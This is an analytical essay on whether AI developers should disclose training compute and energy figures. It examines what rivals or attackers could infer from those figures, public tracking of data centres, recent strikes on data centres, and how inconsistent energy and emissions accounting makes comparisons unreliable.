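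Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities. If Fable 5.1 had stayed under the ceiling, it would have nearly matched Astra with about a ninth of the compute.

But nobody outside Anthropic knows that it did. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers "most of the Claude models we released this year", so the strongest ones could have used more. The figure for Astra's compute is an estimate, and the capability scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 162, with an interval from 159 to 165.

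The general trend also makes the ceiling less surprising. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train. If training efficiency improves fivefold per year, a typical developer could have matched it in 2026 with $10^{26}$. But Anthropic said that some of the models under the ceiling had pushed the frontier, so it has probably done better than a typical developer. A competitor would need the figure for a particular model to work out how much better.

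Outsiders drew this kind of conclusion about Grok 4 without any official figure. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", because Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than competing models trained with less compute.

People with access to a company's real figures can work out more. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. A rival with several years of Anthropic's compute figures could also rule out compute and learn that something else had changed.

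### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Llama 3.1 405B is an unusually easy case. Meta chose a dense model over a mixture-of-experts model and used fairly simple methods after pretraining, both to keep training stable. Many newer models use a mixture of experts and more complex methods after pretraining, and each of these makes it harder for an outsider to draw conclusions from a compute or energy figure.

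To estimate how much text a mixture-of-experts model was trained on from its compute, a rival needs the number of active parameters. Someone who knew only the compute and total size of Reflection AI's Beam, and treated it as a dense model, would estimate the training text at about one twenty-first of the true amount. Someone who estimated Beam's pretraining compute from its energy use, and assumed 40% utilisation, would get more than double the true figure, because average utilisation was 18%.

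Reinforcement learning adds several unknowns. Generating attempts at tasks takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on them takes about six more. Leaving out smaller costs, the total becomes

$$C \approx 6PD + 2PG + 6PT$$

where $P$ is the number of active parameters, $D$ the tokens used in pretraining, $G$ the tokens generated in attempts, and $T$ the tokens from those attempts that the model trains on. Someone who knows only $C$ and $P$ can't solve for the other three. Beam's reinforcement learning took about twice as many GPU-days as its pretraining. If its utilisation had been the same in both stages, a rival who assigned all the compute to pretraining would have overestimated the training text threefold.

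Chip utilisation is probably lower during reinforcement learning, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. An energy total that includes a lot of reinforcement learning therefore tends to correspond to less compute than one would estimate from the usual assumptions.

The split between the stages also affects how good the model is. Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind staff compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so the two models' compute totals would have been nearly identical. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, though o1 also spends more compute on each answer. A competitor would have known from the totals and scores that OpenAI had found something valuable, but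 not that it was reinforcement learning.

### What stays hidden

None of these calculations reveals a developer's methods. Meta's paper describes how the company removed duplicate pages, filtered out low-quality text, chose its training settings and corrected the model's answers. A team that had only the figures of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and 21.6 gigawatt-hours would have to work all of that out for itself.

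A compute or energy figure also doesn't reveal the mix of training data. About half of Llama 3.1's pretraining tokens covered general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% languages other than English. Any other mix of the same size would have taken the same compute and energy. Meta credits the improvements over Llama 2 mainly to better, more varied data and to larger scale, with little change in the model's design. From a compute figure, a rival could have learned only about the increase in scale.

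Even the token count doesn't show exactly how much text Meta used. Meta's new method of splitting text into tokens averaged 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same number of tokens held about 24% more English text.

The model's parameters are the hardest thing to recover. Meta published them, but if a company keeps its parameters private, a competitor would have to steal them or train its own model, however precise the energy figure.

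## What rivals and attackers can already learn without disclosure

Publishing a figure harms a developer's security only if rivals or attackers learn something from it that they couldn't already find out. Anyone can learn where many of the largest AI data centres are and roughly how much computing they can do. It is much harder to find out what happens inside them, so rivals and attackers would learn something new from a figure for one model.

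### Public records of data centres

Companies that build large data centres leave public records. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation tracks AI data centres, describes most of the sources below.

| Source | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, progress of construction, cooling equipment, generators | Can't show the chips or who uses them |
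| Air-quality permits | Number and size of backup generators and gas turbines | Backup power can be far below what the site uses |
| Building permits and tax agreements | Address, owner, planned buildings, sometimes blueprints | Many authorities don't put them online |
| Utility and grid filings | Large new demands for electricity | Plans can change |
| Company announcements | Power capacity, sometimes the number of chips | Companies choose what to announce |
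| Chip sales and financial reports | Roughly how many chips each large company owns | Don't show where the chips are |

Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. Cleanview, which tracks power equipment at data centres, found that these permits often list turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out. Some companies publish details themselves. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of GPUs for Stargate Abilene, a very large site in Texas that serves OpenAI.

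Chip sales help outsiders estimate how much compute a whole company has. Listed chipmakers such as Nvidia must report revenue to investors, so outsiders can check estimates of how many chips they sold. Epoch AI publishes data on chip sales and owners, and estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Disclosing the energy used to train one model would add very little to this information.

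Competitors can also buy this kind of information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data-centre model that draws on satellite images. A government with its own spy satellites can presumably learn more.

### How Epoch AI estimates power and chips

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project is the most detailed public attempt to combine these sources. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes its first 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. A year later the project covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of global AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%.

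The analysts usually start with cooling, because chips turn their electricity into heat and the equipment that removes it generally stands outdoors. They identify the type of equipment on satellite images, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. From there,

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

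IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. To get the number of chips, Epoch AI calculates

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. If the owner hasn't said which chips a site uses, Epoch AI assumes the owner installed the kind it was buying about three months earlier. Epoch AI gives the results in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed at 8-bit precision.

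At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the cooling estimate closely matched a figure calculated from a permit document. Satellite images of one building show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The permit document gave a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts using standard industry conversions.

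But that only confirms the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each of the three finished buildings about 79 megawatts of IT power, well under half of the cooling capacity at the building it checked. The number of chips is even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the first building has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third has 111,000 for the same power, presumably because it assumes the third has newer Google chips. The site totals 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative".

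In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, the model's results were 77–118% of a second estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the model might be less accurate for new sites. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

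The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a power use of 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, and the cooling model does not cover them. A developer that wanted to hide its capacity could perhaps copy that design, but Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

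### The estimate of Anthropic's emissions

In November 2026 the Better Data Center Project, which studies how data centres get their power, estimated the future emissions of Anthropic, which had published no carbon report. *How AI is powered* (2026) started with Anthropic's deals for computing capacity, which totalled 15 gigawatts by October. The project could connect 5.9–9.6 gigawatts of this to particular sites. It then identified the power plants likely to supply each site, including gas turbines on the premises.

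According to the study, generating electricity for these sites could emit 17–38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2028, with a central estimate of 32 million. About 87% of the power would come from gas and 11% from coal. For comparison, power plants in California emitted 31.1 million tonnes in 2024.

The central estimate of 32 million tonnes depends on Anthropic's suppliers building nearly everything on time. At the study's emissions rate, it implies about 67 terawatt-hours of electricity, or an average draw of 7.6 gigawatts over the year. That is 79% of the highest capacity figure for the named sites, near the top of Epoch AI's typical range of 60–80% for average use.

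The study's result also depends heavily on its assumption that fossil-fuel plants will supply Anthropic's extra demand in the short term unless the company pays for new renewable capacity. At the average emissions rate of the US grid, the same electricity would cause about 23 million tonnes of emissions. This lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because grid operators often meet new demand by burning more gas.

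Campaigners can therefore make a serious estimate of a company's emissions without its help, and a rival can use the same study to see where Anthropic plans to run its models. But neither can learn how much energy Anthropic used to train any version of Claude, because the study only forecasts the sites' energy use and doesn't separate training from inference.

### What a figure for one model would add

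Even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. Developers rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the details of these deals are often secret. OpenAI has said it pretrained GPT-6 Astra in Texas, where Epoch AI tracks 15 sites. Satellite images can't show which model the chips are training, when the run started, or how much of the site's capacity is used to answer users' requests instead.

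Stargate Abilene shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the site could perform roughly $6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in three months. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training compute is $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which the site could perform in about two weeks. An outsider who knew only the site's capacity couldn't tell whether OpenAI had spent three months on a run more than six times as large as Astra's or had done no training there.

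A published energy figure would narrow this down a lot. Suppose OpenAI trained a model at Abilene over three months and reported that the computing equipment used 100 gigawatt-hours. If the site ran at 70% of its 824 megawatts, it would have used about 1,250 gigawatt-hours in that time. A rival would learn that this model took only about 8% of the site's electricity and that OpenAI was using or renting out most of the site for something else.

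The rival would need the site and the dates to make that calculation, and an energy total includes neither. Without them, the total would mostly help the rival judge how efficient the developer's methods are. Protecting that information is the strongest commercial argument for secrecy, and none of the public sources comes close to revealing it.

### Attacks on data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. In September, AWS concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites.

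Amazon had not published the locations in detail. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that the company groups its data centres into broad regions and doesn't usually say how many it has. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that these buildings are hard to hide. The security firm Resecurity says that Iranian operatives found data centres using Google Maps, OpenStreetMap and Wikimapia. Resecurity has an interest in describing such threats, but its claim is plausible because anyone can use those maps.

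RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the data centres it attacked, because cloud companies don't reveal where they run each customer's work. Just Security, a legal publication, found no public reports on whether the United States used data centres in the Gulf to store data or run AI. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies and to disrupt daily life. Neither aim requires knowing about a particular model.

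Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes another reported strike in Bahrain about a month later. On 3 April an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a planned OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi. According to The Next Web (2026), the video showed a blurred satellite view followed by sharp night-vision footage, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

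There was little left to hide, because the companies behind Stargate UAE had disclosed the site's size, power and approximate location when they announced it the year before. The Times of Israel reported that it would be part of a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, with one gigawatt of power and probably 100,000 Nvidia chips in its first phase.

The closest thing to a case against disclosure is Ukraine's drone strikes in October on three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Benson (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that two shut down completely and the third lost part of its equipment. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reported on the day of the first strike that the site hit, in Sasovo, housed two supercomputers for training neural networks.

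Yandex had advertised those machines. Its *Supercomputers* page lists 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips for one of them, Chervonenkis, and a power figure of 583, presumably in kilowatts. This might matter to an attacker because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* explains, Russia can't easily replace American chips. Someone who wanted to set back Russian AI would find it very useful to know where the machines were.

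But none of these accounts suggests that Ukraine chose its targets because of the chips. Ukraine said it was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Meduza reports that Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies since late September. Yandex also runs email, maps and cloud services that millions of Russians use, so its data centres would have been attractive targets even without supercomputers.

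These cases suggest that disclosure rules should be more cautious about location than about energy use. An attacker trying to stop a developer from training its next model would want to know which of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list the developer was using. Luccioni and colleagues want developers to publish the location of training along with its energy use. Naming only the country or regional grid would serve most of their purposes without identifying a building.

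### Stealing a model

Theft is a different risk, because a spy who copies a model's parameters gets the finished product. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, lists dozens of ways to steal a model, such as running malicious code, using stolen passwords, tampering with suppliers' equipment, and bribing or threatening staff. Knowing a developer's total compute or energy use wouldn't help much with any of them.

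Once a model is released, a thief can judge its value better from test results than from a compute figure. The compute figure could still help the thief identify which models cost the most to train and might be most worth stealing.

### How small pieces combine

Facts that look harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined, which gives security specialists a better objection to disclosure than the danger of any one figure. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic theory. The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). It let the CIA withhold the names of institutions where it had funded research, because foreign spies might have used them to identify the researchers.

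Epoch AI's work shows that outsiders can narrow an estimate by combining sources. Its six estimates of the power used by each building at Stargate Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and after comparing them it settled on 147. An official figure for a training run would give outsiders another source, probably a better one than most. They could use it to confirm an uncertain guess or to correct other estimates that relied on the same assumptions.

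A rival can combine energy and emissions figures, for example, to infer roughly where a developer trained a model. Dividing the emissions by the energy gives the emissions rate of the local electricity supply. For BLOOM, 24.7 tonnes from roughly 430 megawatt-hours comes to about 0.06 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and few countries have electricity that clean. BLOOM's developers said that they trained it in France, but a rival could have made a short list of countries without being told. If a developer kept the location secret, a rival could compare the list with Epoch AI's map of data centres.

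This would work less well in the United States, where many regions have similar emissions rates. It also fails if the developer publishes only market-based emissions, which can be zero in any location. The security and environmental interests therefore conflict directly, because Luccioni and colleagues want location-based figures.

Any fact might be useful to somebody, so the mosaic argument can justify too much secrecy if nobody has to say which facts combine or what they would reveal. A developer that objects to publishing an energy total should be able to name the other facts a rival would need, show that the rival could get them, and explain what the rival would then know. A developer could fairly easily show that the total would help a rival estimate its efficiency, since anyone can test its model. It would have much more trouble showing that the total would help an attacker find a building.

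### Whether visibility steadies rivals

Some visibility might make countries safer. A government that can't see its rival's data centres may overestimate their size and build faster in response. American fears of a "missile gap" faded in 1961, after US satellite photographs showed how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. In 1972 the two countries agreed not to interfere with the satellites they used to check each other's weapons.

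Public tracking of data centres could have a similar effect, but so far it covers the United States much better than China. Epoch AI (2026) asked for donations to extend its satellite tracking to China and other countries. By November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page listed a report on what Huawei's Horinger site reveals about China's "compute gap". Chinese sites are harder to study, partly because their substations are often inside buildings. Outsiders may also not find the local permits that are useful for studying sites in the United States.

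An accurate picture can also alarm a government by showing that it is far behind, and it might then try to steal its rival's models or attack its data centres. Unlike missiles, data centres can switch quickly between commercial and military use.

The Iranian strikes illustrate the danger when rivals can see a building but don't know what it is for. The Revolutionary Guards told state media that they had attacked partly to find out how the data centres were supporting enemy forces. This may have been an excuse, but an adversary that is unsure what a site does can easily assume the worst.

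Figures for individual models could reduce that uncertainty a little. A rival that saw only the capacity of Stargate Abilene might imagine a training run of $6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and a published total could show that the real one was much smaller. But a government that suspects a secret military project has little reason to trust the developer's own figure, and a truthful report on one public model would not rule out an unannounced one.

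## Whether energy figures are complete and comparable

A developer can truthfully give very different answers when asked how much energy it took to train the same models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, has published enough detail about its Olmo 3 language models to show how much depends on what it counts:

| What the figure covers | Energy (megawatt-hours) |
|---|---|
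| Final pretraining runs, chips only | 830 |
| The same runs, with servers and building | 1,730 |
| All final training runs | 1,950 |
| Those runs, plus experiments and failed runs | 10,250 |
| All of the above, plus generating training data | 12,300 |

The last figure is 15 times the first, and none includes manufacturing the chips or answering users' requests. A buyer comparing Olmo 3 with another model could easily rank them in the wrong order if the developers counted different things.

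### A full account of Olmo 3

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) breaks down the energy used to develop Olmo 3 by stage, and the table above is derived from its results. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters and use all of their parameters on every token. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length before answering.

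The institute trained the models on H100 chips in a Texas data centre and recorded each chip's power draw more than once a second, but didn't meter the rest of the equipment. Morrison and colleagues multiplied the chips' energy by 1.74 to cover the servers and other computing equipment, then by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2. Just over half of the energy they report therefore comes from these two multipliers.

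| Stage | Energy, final runs (megawatt-hours) | Chip-hours, final runs | Chip-hours, experiments and failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,727 | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 |
| Further training on selected data and longer texts | 76 | 62,000 | 2,419,000 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 29 | 21,000 | 278,000 |
| Training on preferred answers | 1 | 2,000 | 65,000 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 100 | 80,000 | 830,000 |
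| Reinforcement learning: adjusting the model | 15 | 36,000 | 467,000 |
| Total | 1,947 | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 |

Experiments and failed runs took 4.6 times as many chip-hours as the final runs, or 82% of the total. The ratio was about 2 for pretraining and 39 for the next stage, when the institute tested many mixtures of data. An earlier study led by Morrison put the development share at about 50% for models with a simpler training process.

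Reasoning made the later stages of training use much more energy. After the stages that both versions share, the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 98 megawatt-hours, 17 times as much as the Instruct model. Most of that energy went into generating attempts at tasks, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, but reinforcement learning still accounted for only 6% of the energy in Olmo 3's final runs. Reinforcement learning took most of the GPU-days in training Reflection AI's Beam, so a pretraining-only figure would leave out far more of that model's training.

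The power readings also show that estimating energy from chip-hours and rated power, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, can overstate energy use. During pretraining the chips drew 620–649 watts, so an estimate based on the H100's rated 700 watts would have been only slightly high. But during reinforcement learning, the chips that adjusted the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new attempts and drew 130–220 watts, so the same method would have overstated their energy use by a factor of three or more.

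The 82% excludes data generation, which took another 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer. Morrison and colleagues used an average power of 200 watts per processor for this work. Judging by their totals, they also applied the Texas data centre's overhead and grid emissions to Frontier, which is in Tennessee. If their estimate is about right, the final runs used 16% of the energy that went into Olmo 3.

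Financial data from other companies suggest the same. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) computing costs in 2024. Their estimates are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are shares of cost, and shares of energy may differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

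Morrison and colleagues argue that their work counters the claim that full accounting is impractical. Their work does show that a developer can track a complicated project across six stages and four finished models. A large company would find this harder because its teams share clusters and one experiment may help several models, but it could record which project each job belongs to and divide shared experiments by a fixed rule. Secrecy is a better reason for a large developer to withhold its development total than the difficulty of calculating it.

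### DeepSeek's \$5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of people mistaking the cost of a final training run for the cost of developing a model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the later stages took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or \$5.576 million at an assumed rental price of \$2 per chip-hour.

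The next sentence of the report said that the total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". DeepSeek also used outputs from one of its R1 models to help train V3 to reason, and the total doesn't appear to include the R1 model's training.

A month later, many people read the figure as the price of building a leading AI model. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, losing nearly \$600 billion in value. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a \$600 billion freakout*, attributed the fall to investors' belief that DeepSeek had matched American models at a fraction of the cost. The New York Sun's *China’s Bargain-Basement DeepSeek Deep Sixes Artificial Intelligence Stocks on Wall Street* described DeepSeek's figure as piddling beside the \$500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned to spend on Stargate, but also warned that it was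 misleading. The article was comparing the rental cost of a single training run with a four-year construction budget.

Some people also applied the \$6 million to R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released that month. Fortune (2025) quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who called this "wildly misleading" because only a lab that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research could train such a model so cheaply. Whether the figure caused the crash in Nvidia's stock is less certain. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* points out that R1 had been available for a week by then and that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips.

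The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent "well over \$500 million" on GPUs during its history, according to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over \$500 Million on Nvidia Chips*. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that training R1 had cost \$294,000 on 512 H800s, but The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just \$294,000* notes that this figure excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. CTV News reported that DeepSeek also acknowledged using older A100 chips in preparatory work.

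None of this proves that the \$5.576 million figure is wrong. The \$500 million figure is not a substitute for it, because it covers hardware that DeepSeek could use for years on many models. If V3's final training run made up the same share of R&D computing costs as Denain and Wu found at other companies, those costs would total roughly \$25–58 million.

DeepSeek clearly stated what its figure left out, but many readers ignored the exclusions. A disclosure rule should therefore require more than a note on method. If DeepSeek had published its development total next to the final-run total, people would have found it much harder to quote the smaller number as the cost of the whole project.

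### Google's median prompt and Mistral's life-cycle study

Figures for inference can differ just as much, depending on what is counted. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) reported that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini Apps used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 of this, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06, and idle machines and data-centre overhead for 0.02 each. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google said this narrower approach was closer to earlier research.

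Outsiders' test results can differ by more than that. Elsworth and colleagues compared two published measurements of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, one of about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and the other of about 3,600. The gap arises partly because some tests process one request at a time, whereas a commercial service handles many together and keeps its chips busier.

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per Gemini prompt covers only text prompts and leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's device. It is also an unusual median, because Google ranked its models by their average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Google chose a median because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. But those prompts still use electricity, so multiplying the figure by the number of prompts wouldn't give Gemini's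 total energy use.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain what that figure included. Nobody can tell from these two figures which service uses less energy.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle analysis, which also counts the impact of making the hardware. Mistral worked on the analysis with the French environment agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it more detailed than anything he had seen from the other large developers. Mistral called it a rough estimate, according to The Decoder.

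| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | 400-token response |
| Electricity | 0.24 watt-hours | Not reported |
| Emissions (carbon dioxide equivalent) | 0.03 grams | 1.14 grams |
| Training | Left out | Included in a total with 18 months of use |
| Making the hardware | Included in emissions | Included |
| Outside review | None reported | Two consultancies |

Mistral's emissions per response are 38 times Google's, but that ratio isn't a reliable measure of their models' relative efficiency. The responses may differ in length, and Google's figure credits the company for buying clean power. Using the local grids' emissions rate would raise Google's figure from 0.03 grams to about 0.09. Mistral didn't publish the electricity figure needed to work out how much of the remaining gap comes from energy use.

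There has been little progress since. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, an August 2026 white paper, found that Google was still the only leading developer to publish energy or emissions per prompt. Amazon's cloud business launched a tool in April 2026 that gives customers their emissions by service and region, but not per token. Microsoft doesn't report AI services separately from the rest of its cloud. Google's figure dates from May 2025 and followed a 33-fold drop in energy per prompt over the previous year, so it is probably a poor guide to the Gemini models people use now.

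### The emissions from making chips

Manufacturing the hardware adds to a model's emissions but not to its measured electricity use, and it makes up a larger share of emissions when the electricity is cleaner. Morrison and colleagues attributed 172 of the 4,251 tonnes emitted for Olmo 3, about 4%, to making the hardware. BLOOM's developers trained it on very clean French electricity, and counting the hardware and other overheads roughly doubled its total.

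These estimates are weak because chipmakers publish little data. The allowance for Olmo 3 works out at about 455 kilograms per chip over a four-year life. The August 2026 white paper cites an Nvidia figure of 164 kilograms for an H100 card, and the rest of the server and building would add 25–40%. Even with that addition, the Olmo 3 figure is about twice as high for much the same equipment.

### How purchased power becomes zero emissions

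Meta reported that training its Llama 3 family produced 11,390 tonnes of emissions under location-based accounting and zero under market-based accounting. Both figures cover the same electricity. The location-based figure reflects the local grid, while the market-based figure credits Meta for the renewable energy it says it buys to match its use.

A wind or solar farm receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell the certificate separately from the power. A company that buys and retires one certificate for every megawatt-hour it uses can report zero emissions from that electricity. It can do this even if a local gas plant powers its data centre and the wind or solar farm is far away and generates at different times of day.

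Google's figures show the effect of clean energy purchases that cover only part of a company's electricity use. In 2024, its electricity caused 345 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, calculated from the local grids that supplied it. Counting the purchases lowered this figure by 251 grams, to 94.

Market-based figures give companies more reason to sign long-term contracts for clean power, because the contracts lower their reported emissions. Such contracts can help developers raise money for new wind farms. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* therefore recommends publishing both market-based and location-based figures. But a cloud company could assign all its clean power to one product and report zero emissions for that product without buying any more, so the white paper also recommends that companies explain how they divide clean power among products.

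Location-based accounting can mislead too, because the grid's average emissions don't describe electricity generated on site. About 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is due to have its own power generation, and nearly three-quarters of that would run on natural gas.

Emissions figures therefore vary much more than energy figures. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) calculates that a training run of 1,000 megawatt-hours would emit about 20 tonnes in Sweden and 700 in Poland. In the disclosure Wan and colleagues recorded, AI21 Labs gave ranges for a single model. Its highest energy figure was 1.3 times the lowest, but its highest emissions figure was 150 times the lowest.

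Specialists can also mix up these figures. The August 2026 white paper pairs Meta's 11,390 tonnes of emissions with 7 million chip-hours for Llama 3.3 70B, but the tonnage is the total for several models. Emitting that much in 7 million chip-hours would require a grid more than twice as carbon-intensive as one run entirely on coal. At the emissions rate Meta used for Llama 3.1, those hours would produce about 2,000 tonnes. The white paper also says that Google cut the energy used per prompt 47-fold, but that figure refers to emissions from electricity.

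### Standards and the fields proposed in August 2026

More than a dozen groups say they are developing standards for AI emissions, according to the white paper, but companies haven't widely adopted any of them. One of the most developed is Software Carbon Intensity for AI, which the Green Software Foundation ratified in 2025 as an extension of an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024. It calculates

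$$\mathrm{SCI} = \frac{E \times I + M}{R}$$

where $E$ is energy, $I$ is the emissions rate of the local grid, $M$ is the share of emissions from making the hardware, and $R$ is a unit of work. Carbon offsets don't count. For inference by a language model, $R$ is the number of tokens. Developers can choose FLOP, training tokens or parameters for training.

That choice makes the standard less useful for comparing models. A mixture-of-experts model looks very efficient per parameter if the developer counts all its parameters rather than just the active ones. A score per unit can also improve while total energy use rises. The foundation acknowledges that companies report their own scores and that nobody is required to check them.

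EU law doesn't yet ensure that disclosures are complete or comparable. The AI Act covers energy use but not emissions or hardware manufacturing, and the Commission has until August 2028 to report on progress towards energy standards. Its current study of measurement methods could lead to a common method sooner.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* is aimed at companies that buy AI services. It lets them start with a crude estimate based on spending, move to one based on tokens, and use the provider's own figures where these exist. For a company spending \$100,000 a year on a leading model, the three methods gave 13.4, 5.4 and 4.5 tonnes in the white paper's example. To improve these estimates, it asks providers for the following:

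| Priority | Information about each model |
|---|---|
| Essential | Model family; energy per 1,000 tokens; emissions per million tokens by both accounting methods; region |
| Important | Separate energy figures for input and output tokens; training emissions per million tokens; share of power generated on site; PUE; period measured and expiry date |
| Optional | Hardware emissions; method used; outside verification; water use |

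A provider would keep its total training emissions secret and publish only that total divided by the number of tokens it expects the model to process over its lifetime. Rivals couldn't work out the training energy from this figure without knowing the token forecast, but buyers couldn't check the figure either. A provider could cut it tenfold by forecasting ten times as much use. In the white paper's example, training makes up from 5% to 83% of the buyer's emissions, depending on the forecast.

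### Choices a rule would have to fix

The proposed fields would help a company estimate its own emissions, but a rule on training energy would have to settle several other questions:

- **Which runs count.** Developers should report the final training run and the rest of development separately, and include every stage after pretraining in both.
- **How to divide shared work.** When a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the white paper would count the energy used to generate the data but not the energy used to train the large model. Experiments that help several models need a similar convention.
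- **Where to measure.** The main figure should cover the whole building's share of electricity, with the chips' energy and any multipliers shown separately.
- **When to estimate.** A developer that can't get a meter reading should have to give a range, rather than enter "N/A" as the EU's form allows.
- **How to report inference.** A typical prompt should come with the average and the total, for a stated period and type of request.
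- **How to count emissions.** Both accounting methods should appear beside the electricity figure, with on-site generation listed separately.

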